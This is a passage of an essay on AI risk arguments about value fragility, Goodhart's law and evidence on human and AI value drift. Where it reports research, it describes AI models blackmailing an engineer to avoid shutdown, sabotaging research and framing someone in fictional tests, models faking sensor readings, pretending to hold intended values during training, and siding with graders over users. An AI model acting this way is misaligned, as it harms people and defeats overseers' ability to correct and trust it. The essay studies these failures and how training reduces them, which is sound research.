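Someone can agree with Hanson that the argument proves too much and still fear AI. They give up the premise that any future shaped by different values is nearly worthless, because it applies to our great-grandchildren as well as to AIs, and look for one that covers only the agents they are worried about. They no longer have to account for great-grandchildren, but they have to defend a new argument that usually needs more premises than the original.

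### How close is close enough

The general premise treats human values as a single point, and any future guided by other values as lost. Grace argued in August 2022 that human values are more like a region. People might well disagree even after unlimited reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how their thinking went. If an AI's values fell inside this region, you should expect its rule to be no worse than rule by other people.

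She allows for an exception. You would lose a great deal if you had expected to control a small share of the future, and if a future built to your values were vastly better than one built to anyone else's. But then other people's values would already be a serious problem for you, even without AI.

Grace draws a larger region around this one, containing values that aren't ours but whose holders can be kept from doing serious harm by incentives. For example, particularly evil people mostly don't do anything too terrible, because it isn't in their interests. She expects this outer region to be smaller for more capable creatures, presumably because they have less to fear from the rest of us.

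The question is then how far training leaves an AI from the intended values, and whether that is close enough. Grace mentioned two things that could make the distance large. Training uses a limited number of examples, which leaves some error, though more data reduces it. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, and its real values could be almost anything. Without pretence, she thought, the distance might be very small. If people also learn their values largely from examples, the differences between their values come from a similar process and may be about as large.

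She also compared values with faces. Yudkowsky's examples each remove a whole component of value, such as boredom, and a face is fragile in the same way, since it looks badly wrong without a nose. But the image generators of 2022 almost never left out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, as a child drawing a face may forget the nose, but a system that learns from a huge number of examples makes other kinds of mistake. Grace wrote this three months before ChatGPT was released, when few people had any experience of AIs that act on what they have learned about values, so the comparison was a guess about where machine learning would lead.

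In Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Grace found critics who agreed that some small errors are harmless. Let U measure what we really value and V what the AI values, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε, whatever state the world is in. Let u be the state that is best by our measure, and v the state the AI chooses because it is best by its own. Then

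U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the AI ranks v at least as high as u. The other two hold because the measures differ by at most ε. If the best possible future is worth 100 and the measures never differ by more than 1, then the AI's favourite future is worth at least 98, however powerful the AI is. The general premise is therefore false on this reading of "slightly different".

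Jenner and Treutlein fear another kind of error, in which an AI's values are almost exactly right in every situation that people can easily judge and completely wrong elsewhere. Suppose people train an AI by rewarding it when their sensors show that all is well. As long as the AI can't interfere with the sensors, it generally has to make things go well to get good readings. Once it can interfere, it may produce good readings without making things go well. Such an AI would prefer a disaster with good readings to a good world with bad ones, even though its values agreed with ours in nearly every case anyone had checked.

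### What happens when an agent pushes a value to its maximum

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways this can happen. The most relevant here is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone pushes one of them to an extreme.

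They give wind speed as an example. An instrument may read too low above the speed it was designed for, so its readings may predict damage well on ordinary days and badly in a hurricane. The relationship can also fail because someone learned a simplified version of it. A straight line may fit a short stretch of a curve very well, but the error grows farther from that stretch. In either case, the problem gets worse the harder people select for the measure.

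*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes typical outputs, which avoid the problem, from the results of optimising too hard. Jenner and Treutlein make the same distinction in their reply to Grace's comparison with faces. An image generator produces typical faces, but if you instead search for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like, the result is not a face. So her comparison is reassuring about an AI that behaves as a typical decent person would, but less so about one that looks for the best possible world by its own standards.

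Carlsmith thinks extremal Goodhart is the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for the fragility of value. Suppose an AI's values and ours are correlated across the range of worlds we are used to. A superintelligence would search a vastly larger range, where the correlation may no longer hold. If it doesn't, the fact that a world is the best possible by the AI's standards is no evidence of its value by ours, and we should expect it to be worth as much as a random arrangement of matter, which is roughly nothing. He doesn't consider the argument airtight, because it leaves unexplained when and why the correlation would break down.

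Mathematicians have made some progress on that question. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the harm depends on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied cases in which the gap is related to the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are unrelated and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1. If we select for a very high M, the expected value of G is about four-fifths of M. The measure becomes almost useless for ranking the top candidates, but selecting for a higher M still raises the expected value of G, so the 2025 paper calls the effect benign.

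In another of their examples, enormous errors are much more common and tend to occur where G is low. With one choice of parameters, raising M tenfold divides the expected value of G by about a hundred. So extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong value can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how the errors are distributed. But Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that in real settings we can observe neither the goal nor the error directly.

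The danger also depends on how hard the agent optimises for its goal. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the claim that every wrongly specified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation from the claim that there is a single level at which all such goals are dangerous. The first claim could be true but no cause for concern if a nearly right goal became dangerous only at a level no AI will ever reach. A useful argument therefore needs rough estimates of how wrong the goal will be and how hard the AI will pursue it.

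Yudkowsky has himself moved some way in this direction. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that the 2025 book "does not go very hard on the old Fragility of Value thesis", because current methods are too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to get parts of our values more or less right in training, and then find that what best satisfies them in the wider world is very different from what its makers hoped for. This version doesn't imply that every small difference is fatal, but it still relies on what happens when an AI maximizes the values it has.

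### Why human beings would be spared

The reasoning about extremes isn't specific to machines, so if it works, it should apply to any two people whose values differ. Carlsmith asks what prevents it from doing so. Even classical utilitarians might find on reflection that they have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each would then regard a universe full of the others' version as a waste.

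One reply is that people differ from each other much less than they differ from AIs, but the original argument includes no threshold below which a difference is harmless. Jenner and Treutlein suggest that most differences among humans are harmless, since presumably everyone who knew that an AI was faking its sensor readings would object. They may be right about fake readings, but people disagree about some extreme cases. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. Given enough power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient machinery for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God, and each would think the other had ruined the future.

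Another answer is that human desires are limited. Most people want a comfortable house and have no use for a galaxy, so once they have enough, they might leave the rest to others. Carlsmith replies that if limited desires protect us from each other, perhaps developers could give AIs limited desires too.

The balance of power is a more convincing answer. The utilitarian and the Christian can share a soup kitchen because neither rules the universe. On this account, extremal Goodhart is a problem for anyone, human or AI, who pushes their values to the extreme and has the power to impose the result on everybody else.

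The argument for AI risk assumes that a future is nearly worthless if one agent with different values controls it. A defender can narrow this premise to agents that also optimise hard. The narrower premise still applies to some humans, and AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that worries about what people would do with more power apply to anything that empowers them. This leaves open whether AI is worse in this respect than other desirable technologies. Anyone who thinks it is worse has to argue that it could concentrate power more than earlier inventions did.

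### Corporations and governments as companions

Corporations are another possible companion in guilt, alongside human descendants. Kuipers (2012), who considered the risk of a robot takeover very small, observed that we already share the world with artificial agents, namely corporations. Grace made this a parity objection by restating the argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals, and we don't know how to give them exactly the goals we want. A company that pursues only revenue may be useful for a time and then gain enough influence to do great harm. Corporations can do things no individual could, and they seek power. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take control of the future and ruin it.

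Corporations do cause real problems, as Grace says, but few people expect them to end humanity. In one respect they are better companions than our descendants. We have centuries of experience with corporations and none with people of the distant future, so the costliness claim rests on evidence instead of a forecast. The companionship claim is weaker, because corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leave or go to the police.

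Grace anticipates the reply that corporations may be safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. But she says the original argument then needs to be narrowed to mention these differences, so that it applies to AIs and not to companies.

Jenner and Treutlein are less worried about corporations than about AI because a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It has relatively few members, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort to coordination. They think AIs could become far more capable than groups of humans can. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

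This answer succeeds only because it adds a premise about power relative to everyone else, so surpassing a single person, as a corporation already does, is no longer enough. Jenner and Treutlein also accept a little of the conclusion, since they think economic competition could produce very bad outcomes in the long run, though much more slowly than AI. AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, still listed corporations among the unanswered objections in 2024. It also suggested that whatever stops companies from overpowering us might work on AIs. For example, people keep track of which companies they can trust, and companies have to compete for customers.

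Governments are a more worrying comparison. Those of the United States and China are much larger than any corporation, and both have nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers have apparently come close to using theirs on several occasions, and some governments have killed millions of people. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, but new technology could conceivably change that. If the argument about AI implies that a sufficiently powerful government might destroy humanity or rule it permanently, many people would accept that implication.

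The costliness claim is therefore much weaker for governments than for corporations. Corporations may look harmless partly because governments don't let them own nuclear missiles. Together, the two cases suggest that danger grows with power, which fits the narrowed premise better than the general one. But they don't suggest that power always leads to extermination. As AI Impacts points out, strong countries today may control weaker ones but don't wipe them out, and most colonies eventually became independent.

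### The narrower argument

With these conditions added, the argument about AI could run as follows:

1. Nobody who holds our values will successfully steer how a superintelligent AI gets its own.
2. This AI will become far more capable than everyone else combined.
3. It will exist alongside us.
4. It will optimise hard, pushing its goals as far as it can instead of stopping when it has done enough.
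5. An agent of which all this is true will probably kill us and leave a future with almost nothing of worth.
6. So the AI will probably do both.

The lethal conclusion needs the third premise and the value conclusion doesn't, because a ruler who appeared long after our deaths couldn't kill us but could still waste the universe.

The fifth premise replaces the general premise and applies to any agent that meets the four conditions. The table shows how it applies to AIs and the proposed companions.

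| Agent | Unsteered by holders of our values? | More capable than all others combined? | Alongside us? | Optimises hard? | Condemned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One superintelligent AI | Disputed | Yes, if it gets far enough ahead | Yes | Disputed | If both disputed answers are yes |
| Many rival AIs | Disputed | Only if they act together | Yes | Disputed | Only if they also act together |
| A corporation | Partly, since owners, staff and laws steer it | No | Yes | Within limits | No |
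| A government | Partly, since some answer to voters | None so far | Yes | Some have tried | Only if one ruled everyone |
| Ordinary descendants | Partly, since parents steer a little | No, they aren't one agent | Only the next few generations | Rarely | No |
| Fast-changing descendants | Mostly | Only if they act together | Yes | Unknown | Only if united and single-minded |

The narrowed argument no longer implies that the rest of the world's descendants threaten Hanson's Icelanders, because those descendants won't be a single agent. It also gives no reason to worry about ordinary great-grandchildren, even if their opinions would shock us.

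Fast-changing descendants come closest to the AIs. Suppose emulated human brains run a thousand times faster than ours, their culture has drifted far from ours, and they form a bloc stronger than everyone else. The narrowed argument would imply that they are dangerous, provided they also pushed their goals to the limit. This does little to discredit the argument, because Hanson himself thinks that older generations could come into conflict with such people and might lose their property. To show that the narrowed argument proves too much, a critic would instead need a companion that we are confident is harmless.

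The value conclusion still applies to more distant descendants who live under a permanent world government with strange and unlimited ambitions. Most people would find that easy to believe. Someone who accepts it needn't distrust every living person whose values differ from theirs, because ordinary people don't meet the conditions either.

The conditions have justifications other than protecting great-grandchildren. The need for power explains why we tolerate corporations, and the need for hard optimisation follows from the mathematics of extremes. Earlier replies to Hanson had already cited steering and overlap in time as differences between AI and descendants, and the narrowed argument uses them as premises. None of the conditions depends on what something is made of, so an AI that fails to meet one of them is also exempt.

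### What the added premises cost

Each condition that exempts a companion case from the argument is another claim that must be true of AI. Suppose the argument has five premises, and you give them made-up probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, each conditional on the premises before it. The probability that all five are true is the product of these figures, about 0.15. To reach the 90 percent that MIRI puts on extinction, the five probabilities would have to average about 0.98.

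Anyone who judges each premise separately and multiplies the probabilities will probably get too low a figure, because the premises aren't independent. An AI that has become more capable than everyone else combined may have got there partly by pursuing its goals hard, so the fourth premise is likelier if the second is true. The product also leaves out catastrophes that don't meet all the conditions, such as a war that two rival AIs start. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, Grace and her colleagues gave no figures, but they judged that each premise of their own version had a substantial probability, and that the conclusion therefore had a non-negligible probability. They added that whether the argument works is a quantitative question.

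The other premises need evidence, but the third needs almost none in the case of AI, unless people stop building AI or developing it takes far longer than anyone expects.

To support the premise about steering, the defender must show more than that training is imperfect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors in approximation, estimation and optimisation guarantee that a trained model will deviate from its intended objective, however well people specify it. Even if this is true of every model, it doesn't establish whether the deviation is closer to Grace's misshapen face or to the faked sensor readings. The defender needs evidence of what AIs do in situations unlike their training, especially when they could gain by behaving badly. Findings from current systems matter more here than analogies with evolution.

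The premise about capability is probably the hardest to defend. Grace points out that human power comes mainly from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, and that a genius alone in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace asks how much thinking AIs will do in total, and how much of it will serve their own goals. She thinks AIs with a combined ability just above von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, but that AIs with the combined ability of a million present-day civilisations probably could.

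The threshold also rises over time. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca empire with 168 soldiers armed with swords, crossbows and lances. A modern soldier is far better armed than any of them, but couldn't take even a small city alone, because everyone else has better weapons too. Similarly, an AI that could overpower the world of 2022 might fail against a world full of other AIs. Jenner and Treutlein answer that people will keep building more capable systems, so some AI will eventually cross the threshold wherever it is. That would follow if AIs improve faster than the defences against them, or if enough of them collude, so a defender of the second premise has to show one or the other.

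Grace most directly doubts the premise about optimising hard. Her example is that controlling the universe would no doubt help her find good romance, but trying to get control would take an absurd amount of effort. Taking over might be easier for an AI, but for the argument to work, it would have to be so much easier that a ridiculous plan became clearly the best one. Many useful systems may also do their jobs without looking for strange new ways to do them better. AI Impacts compares them with horses, which pursue goals to some extent and are plausibly more useful to us than horses that zealously optimised for something would be.

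Jenner and Treutlein reply that this depends on how difficult the job is. Driving a car across town requires no strange methods. But an AI asked to do something that humanity has failed to do can succeed only by finding a new method, and most new methods will include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes the jobs harder. An AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election may be harmless until the other party has one too and each side needs something stronger.

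Even an AI that finds new methods need not maximise every one of its values. Carlsmith notes that an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible. An AI that ruled out seizing power in the same way could have quite alien values and still be safe, just as a program can reliably recognise photographs of cats without being able to produce the most cat-like image imaginable. To support the fourth premise, a defender would have to show that an AI will abandon such refusals when it is capable enough and wants something badly enough. Carlsmith isn't convinced that it will, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on these refusals in AIs that are smarter than us and have motives strange to us.

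## Evidence on how human values and AI values change

The companionship claim is partly an empirical claim about how human and AI values change. The available evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet study a superintelligence or the people of the distant future. Social scientists have surveyed people about their values for decades, and AI researchers have recently run many experiments on how models behave in situations that differ from their training.

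### How far people's values have moved

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions since 1981. In *Worldwide Divergence of Values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared answers from 76 countries up to 2022 and found that national values had moved apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from the rest. Some theorists had expected modern life to make national cultures more alike, so even the general direction of change was hard to foresee. Opinions on a single issue can also change very fast. When Gallup asked Americans whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages, 27 percent said yes in 1996 and 71 percent in 2023. These findings give Hanson some support.

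Other values hardly differ from place to place. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared how people rank ten broad values as guides to their lives, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and samples of schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. Nearly everywhere, people put benevolence (care for those close to them) near the top and power over others near the bottom. Societies with such different histories are unlikely to agree by chance, so something probably limits how much culture can change values. If the limit is human nature, AIs may not share it, and the companionship claim is weaker. If it comes from the demands of living in groups, it might apply to AIs that have to get along with others. The labels are also very broad. A slave owner could sincerely have put kindness to his family first, so people with similar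 rankings can still hold very different moral views.

Surveys miss some of the most stable values because researchers have no reason to ask questions that almost everyone would answer the same way, such as whether people would rather feel something than nothing. Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value, including boredom and the enjoyment of experience, are of this kind. Surveys therefore measure how much people's disagreements change, but provide very little evidence about whether shared values could disappear.

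The forty-year survey record is also too short for us to tell how values change over the long run. If they move steadily in one direction, they will move 25 times as far in a thousand years as they did in forty. If each forty-year stretch goes in a new random direction, they will typically get only about five times as far, since five is the square root of 25. If something keeps pulling them back, they may never get much further than they are today. Our view of the people of the year 3000 depends heavily on which of these is right.

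Adults mostly keep the outlook they have when they reach adulthood. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) analyzed repeated surveys of the same Americans between 2006 and 2014, covering 183 attitudes and habits. They found that most changes in a person's answers were measurement error or did not last. Lasting changes were somewhat more likely among young people and on prominent public issues. If values settle early, much of the change in a society has to come from new generations replacing old ones. Similarly, a company usually changes the values of its AI models by training a new version, but it can do this every few months.

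### Whether values keep pace with the economy

Hanson's forecast that we may live to meet our strange descendants depends on his assumption that the rate of cultural change roughly follows the rate of economic and technological change. Inglehart and Baker (2000) tested a related idea in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, using surveys from 65 societies. They found that economic development was associated with a shift towards more secular and tolerant values. But historically Protestant, Orthodox and Confucian societies still had distinct values after allowing for differences in development. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes tend to have similar values.

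Wealth and values are correlated, but the correlation doesn't show which changes first. Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2018) investigated the order in *Religious Change Preceded Economic Change in the 20th Century*. They had no surveys from 1910, so they treated older people's answers as a record of the decades in which those people grew up. This works only if values settle early in life, as Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest they mostly do. They found that a decline in religion generally came before economic growth, and that tolerance for individual rights predicted growth even better. If that is right, a sudden economic boom need not change people's values.

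None of these studies directly tests Hanson's assumption about the speed of cultural change. South Korea went from poverty to wealth within one lifetime. If he is right, South Koreans should have gone through several generations' worth of cultural change in that time, and people in slow-growing countries should have changed much less. Even a clear result from that comparison would cover growth of perhaps 10 percent a year, far below what Hanson forecasts. The evidence supports a link between wealth and culture but gives little reason to trust his extrapolation to much faster growth.

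### What passes from parents to children

Jennings and Niemi (1968), in *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child*, compared the answers of about 1,700 American high-school seniors with those of their parents. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the association between children's and parents' party loyalty was 0.47. It was weaker on four policy questions, including 0.34 for the government's role in racially integrating schools and only 0.05 for whether someone should be free to make speeches against religion. American parents in 1965 evidently passed on their political opinions only weakly.

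These parent-child correlations measure something slightly different from drift, so they may be weaker evidence against the claim that parents steer their children's values than they seem. If every child in a country were exactly ten points more liberal than their parents, the correlation would be perfect even though every child differed from their parents. The correlation would be zero if children picked their opinions at random from those of all the adults around them, yet the country as a whole would stay the same. To measure drift, we need to separate changes in the average from what happens within families.

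An equation that George Price published in 1970 does this, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for AI training. Let *T* be the average level of a trait in a population, *s* the level in one member, and *ω* the member's share of the next generation compared with the average. Then

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω* Δ*s*].

The first term, selection, is positive if members with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second, transmission, measures how far descendants differ from the members they came from.

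Suppose half the adults in a country are religious, and they have three children for every two that the other adults have. If all children took after their parents, 60 percent of the next generation would be religious, so selection adds 10 percentage points. But suppose a quarter of the religious families' children lose their faith and none of the other children become religious. Transmission then subtracts 15 points, and the share falls to 45 percent despite the religious families' larger size.

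In the AI version, the population consists of possible prompt-answer pairs, and training makes some answers more likely than others. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model produces it, so for traits visible in the output, the transmission term is zero and all change comes from selection. Selection can also spread an unrewarded trait that tends to accompany a rewarded one, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking.

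The researchers tested this on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and training rewarded only correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the hint. In different runs, the hint was right between 10 and 90 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. A random guess among four options is right only a quarter of the time, so following the hints had earned more reward than guessing, and training reinforced the habit.

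Price's equation covers both cases, but this does little to support the companionship claim, because the equation is a form of bookkeeping that would work equally well for the restaurants in a town. It also doesn't forecast anything by itself, because the researchers could calculate *ω* only by comparing the model before and after each step of training. The equation is more useful for locating a difference between the two cases. Developers choose the rewards that drive selection in AI training, even if they fail to foresee which other traits will spread along with the rewarded ones. Among humans, values can change quickly through transmission, with hardly any selection by family size. Support for same-sex marriage more than doubled in about one generation, much too fast for differences in family size to explain it.

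AI models can also inherit traits from other models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed three lineages of models for ten generations. The first model learned a trait from text about owls, and its successors trained on numbers. A keyword search found the trait in 56 percent of answers to a set of test prompts in the first of these generations and 21 percent in the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model without the trait. The share fell by an average of about a tenth of its value per generation, though most of the decline came early. A measure of the models' internal activity declined less, which suggests that the models kept some of the trait but it no longer affected what they wrote.

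This experiment makes Hanson's claim that AIs will pass on what they get from us a little more plausible. But it passed on a love of owls through numbers, which is very unlike how parents pass traits to their children. A harmful trait might be passed on the same way, and people who read the training data would have trouble spotting it.

### How training carries over to new situations

The first premise of the argument about AI is that training does not fix what a mind will want in new conditions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case from earlier research. An AI played a game that rewarded it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin, and its behaviour in training did not reveal the difference.

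*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic dealt with a similar problem. In tests using fictional scenarios, some of its Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well when faced with similar temptations reduced the bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent of cases. When the example responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1 percent.

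The researchers got an equally good result from a set of examples about a twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptations. In these examples, a person faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the model never has to resist temptation itself. The model trained on them also did better on a broader audit than models that had practised on the test-like cases. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, and without this step the rate was 19 percent.

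These results count against the strongest version of the first premise, that we can predict nothing about a mind's values from its training. They also make AIs seem more like children, who may learn more from understanding why cheating is wrong than from a list of situations in which they shouldn't cheat. But nobody knew in advance which training would work. Kutasov and colleagues call several of their findings surprising and say they can't fully explain them. They found the good method by trying many, which is possible only while failures do little harm and researchers can see them.

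Their explanation for the original misbehaviour bears on Hanson's view that AIs inherit our culture. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from human writing. Science fiction contains many treacherous AIs, so a model that takes a test for the start of a dramatic story may act as the AIs in such stories usually do. In one test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended values, together with new stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

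AIs inherit human culture, but they may adopt parts of it that people rarely do. Children read about Dracula without concluding that they are expected to behave like him, because they already know they are not vampires. A language model has to learn what kind of thing it is from much the same text that it learns everything else from.

Researchers still don't know whether good values usually spread beyond the training examples. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. Lindsey (2026), at Anthropic, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability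 team priorities update*. He thinks efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in a narrow range of contexts. A person's character also varies with the setting, and plenty of people are kind at home and ruthless at work. People and AI models differ in degree here, but nobody has measured by how much.

Without an external standard, models can develop very different personas. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, for each answer it gave to questions about itself and about moral dilemmas. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same questions in the same order. One ended up declaring its love for the universe, another sounded like a loyal party member, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project. Still, if unguided human culture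 works in a similar way, Hanson's worry about our descendants is more serious than his critics allow. However, human cultures have had thousands of years to drift, and none has become incoherent. People have to find food and raise children, so the world constantly corrects them in a way that it did not correct Zhong's models.

### Whether models come to want the reward

An AI could also learn to care about whatever its training rewards, rather than the task its developers had in mind. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more often with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate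 this in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect, so it may depend on how developers train a particular system.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research and three other organisations, tries to predict when this will happen. It gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning (training through rewards). It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that succeed everywhere, such as trying to please the grader. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the tasks can make thoughts about reward become dominant, even if very few of a system's early thoughts are about reward.

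This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where more varied safety training improved behaviour, but both findings can be right. If every reward in a varied set goes to decent behaviour, a model can earn all of them either by being decent or by trying to please the grader, so the rewards don't distinguish between the two. But only trying to please the grader earns every reward if some go to behaviour that merely looks good. Kutasov and colleagues say they would not expect their methods to stop models from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

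Reward-seeking would make AIs rather unlike us. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving as many descendants as possible, but few people organise their lives around that. A reward-seeking AI would be easier to predict than a person in one respect, since we would know roughly what its goal was, but this would be little comfort if seizing control of the grader were the surest way to achieve it. Reward-seeking would also weaken the companionship claim in a way that Hanson's critics rarely mention, because the danger would come from an AI that had learned the aim of its training too well.

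### What people and models profess

Surveys record what people say about their values, which can be a poor guide to what they do. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. More than 90 percent of those that replied said they would not.

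Language models also have such a gap. Shen, Clark and Mitra (*Mind the Value-Action Gap*, 2025) asked models how far they agreed with various values, then had them choose among actions that expressed or went against those values, across twelve cultures and eleven social topics. The choices matched the professed values imperfectly, and the match varied greatly by model and topic. People and models seem alike in this respect, but the models were choosing among descriptions of actions, whereas LaPiere's hotel clerks had real guests in front of them.

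In the Claude experiments, models that gave better answers to open questions about their values also tended to blackmail less, so their answers were some evidence of how they would behave. But a model could give one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself. Models' written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Humans can also do this, but we have long experience of judging them by their conduct.

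### What a common scale would need

To decide whether AIs or descendants will be further from us, or whether either will be close enough in Grace's sense, we would have to measure both on one scale. The nearest thing to such a scale comes from a comparison of cultures. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, borrowed a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. They treated each survey question as a gene and each answer as a variant of it. The distance between two groups on a question is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between the groups rather than within them:

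*F* = (total variation − variation within groups) / total variation.

Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another group of the same size answer yes to a question. The variation in yes-or-no answers is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. Across both groups, half say yes, so the total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each group, it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The distance between the groups is (0.25 − 0.09)/0.25 = 0.64. If the groups had split 60 to 40 and 40 to 60, the distance would be only 0.04.

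In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's models of the time questions from the World Values Survey. The models' answers were most like those of people in the United States and culturally similar countries, and the similarity tended to fall as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew (a correlation of −0.70). On this measure, the models were closer to Americans than many living people are, so treating it as a measure of danger would imply that those people are more dangerous than the models.

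The survey leaves out everything people agree on, so a common scale would have to include questions that no human would bother to ask another, such as whether a world with nobody in it to enjoy anything would be a loss. It would also have to record behaviour, preferably when the agent doesn't know it is being tested, and in situations unlike those it grew up or trained in. The most important of these is having power over others. History has many examples of people with such power, some of them terrible. No AI has ever had the kind of power that the argument is about, and a laboratory can only imitate it in ways that a clever model might recognise as a test.

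The scale would need weights too, because some disagreements matter more than others. One could add up the differences like this:

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ is how often the agent makes a certain choice in situation *i*, *h*ᵢ is how often people today make it, and *w*ᵢ is how much the choice matters. Imagine descendants who differ from us completely in 30 situations out of 100, all to do with religion, manners and family life. Imagine an AI that differs from us in just one, because it would kill people who were in its way. With equal weights of 1, the descendants score 30 and the AI scores 1. If we give the killing a weight of 1,000, the AI scores 1,000.

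Adding up the differences already assumes that value isn't fragile. If value is fragile, multiplying would be more accurate, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of a future that one flaw can spoil. Someone who adds will find that most descendants are tolerably close to us, but someone who multiplies may find that hardly anyone is. We would have to decide whether value is fragile before building the scale, so we can't use the scale to test the fragility thesis.

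Changes that we would endorse on reflection aren't drift, so they should also be given no weight. Deliberative polls, which question people again after several days of briefing and discussion, give a rough idea of which changes these are. But philosophers have in mind much more reflection than a few days allow, and there is no agreed way to find out what a model would endorse on reflection.

For now, people have to rely on judgement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, compared what Claude 3 Opus would want if its values developed through ideal reflection with what a median human would want. He called the choice between them "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude, but he is still very worried about the alignment of future systems.
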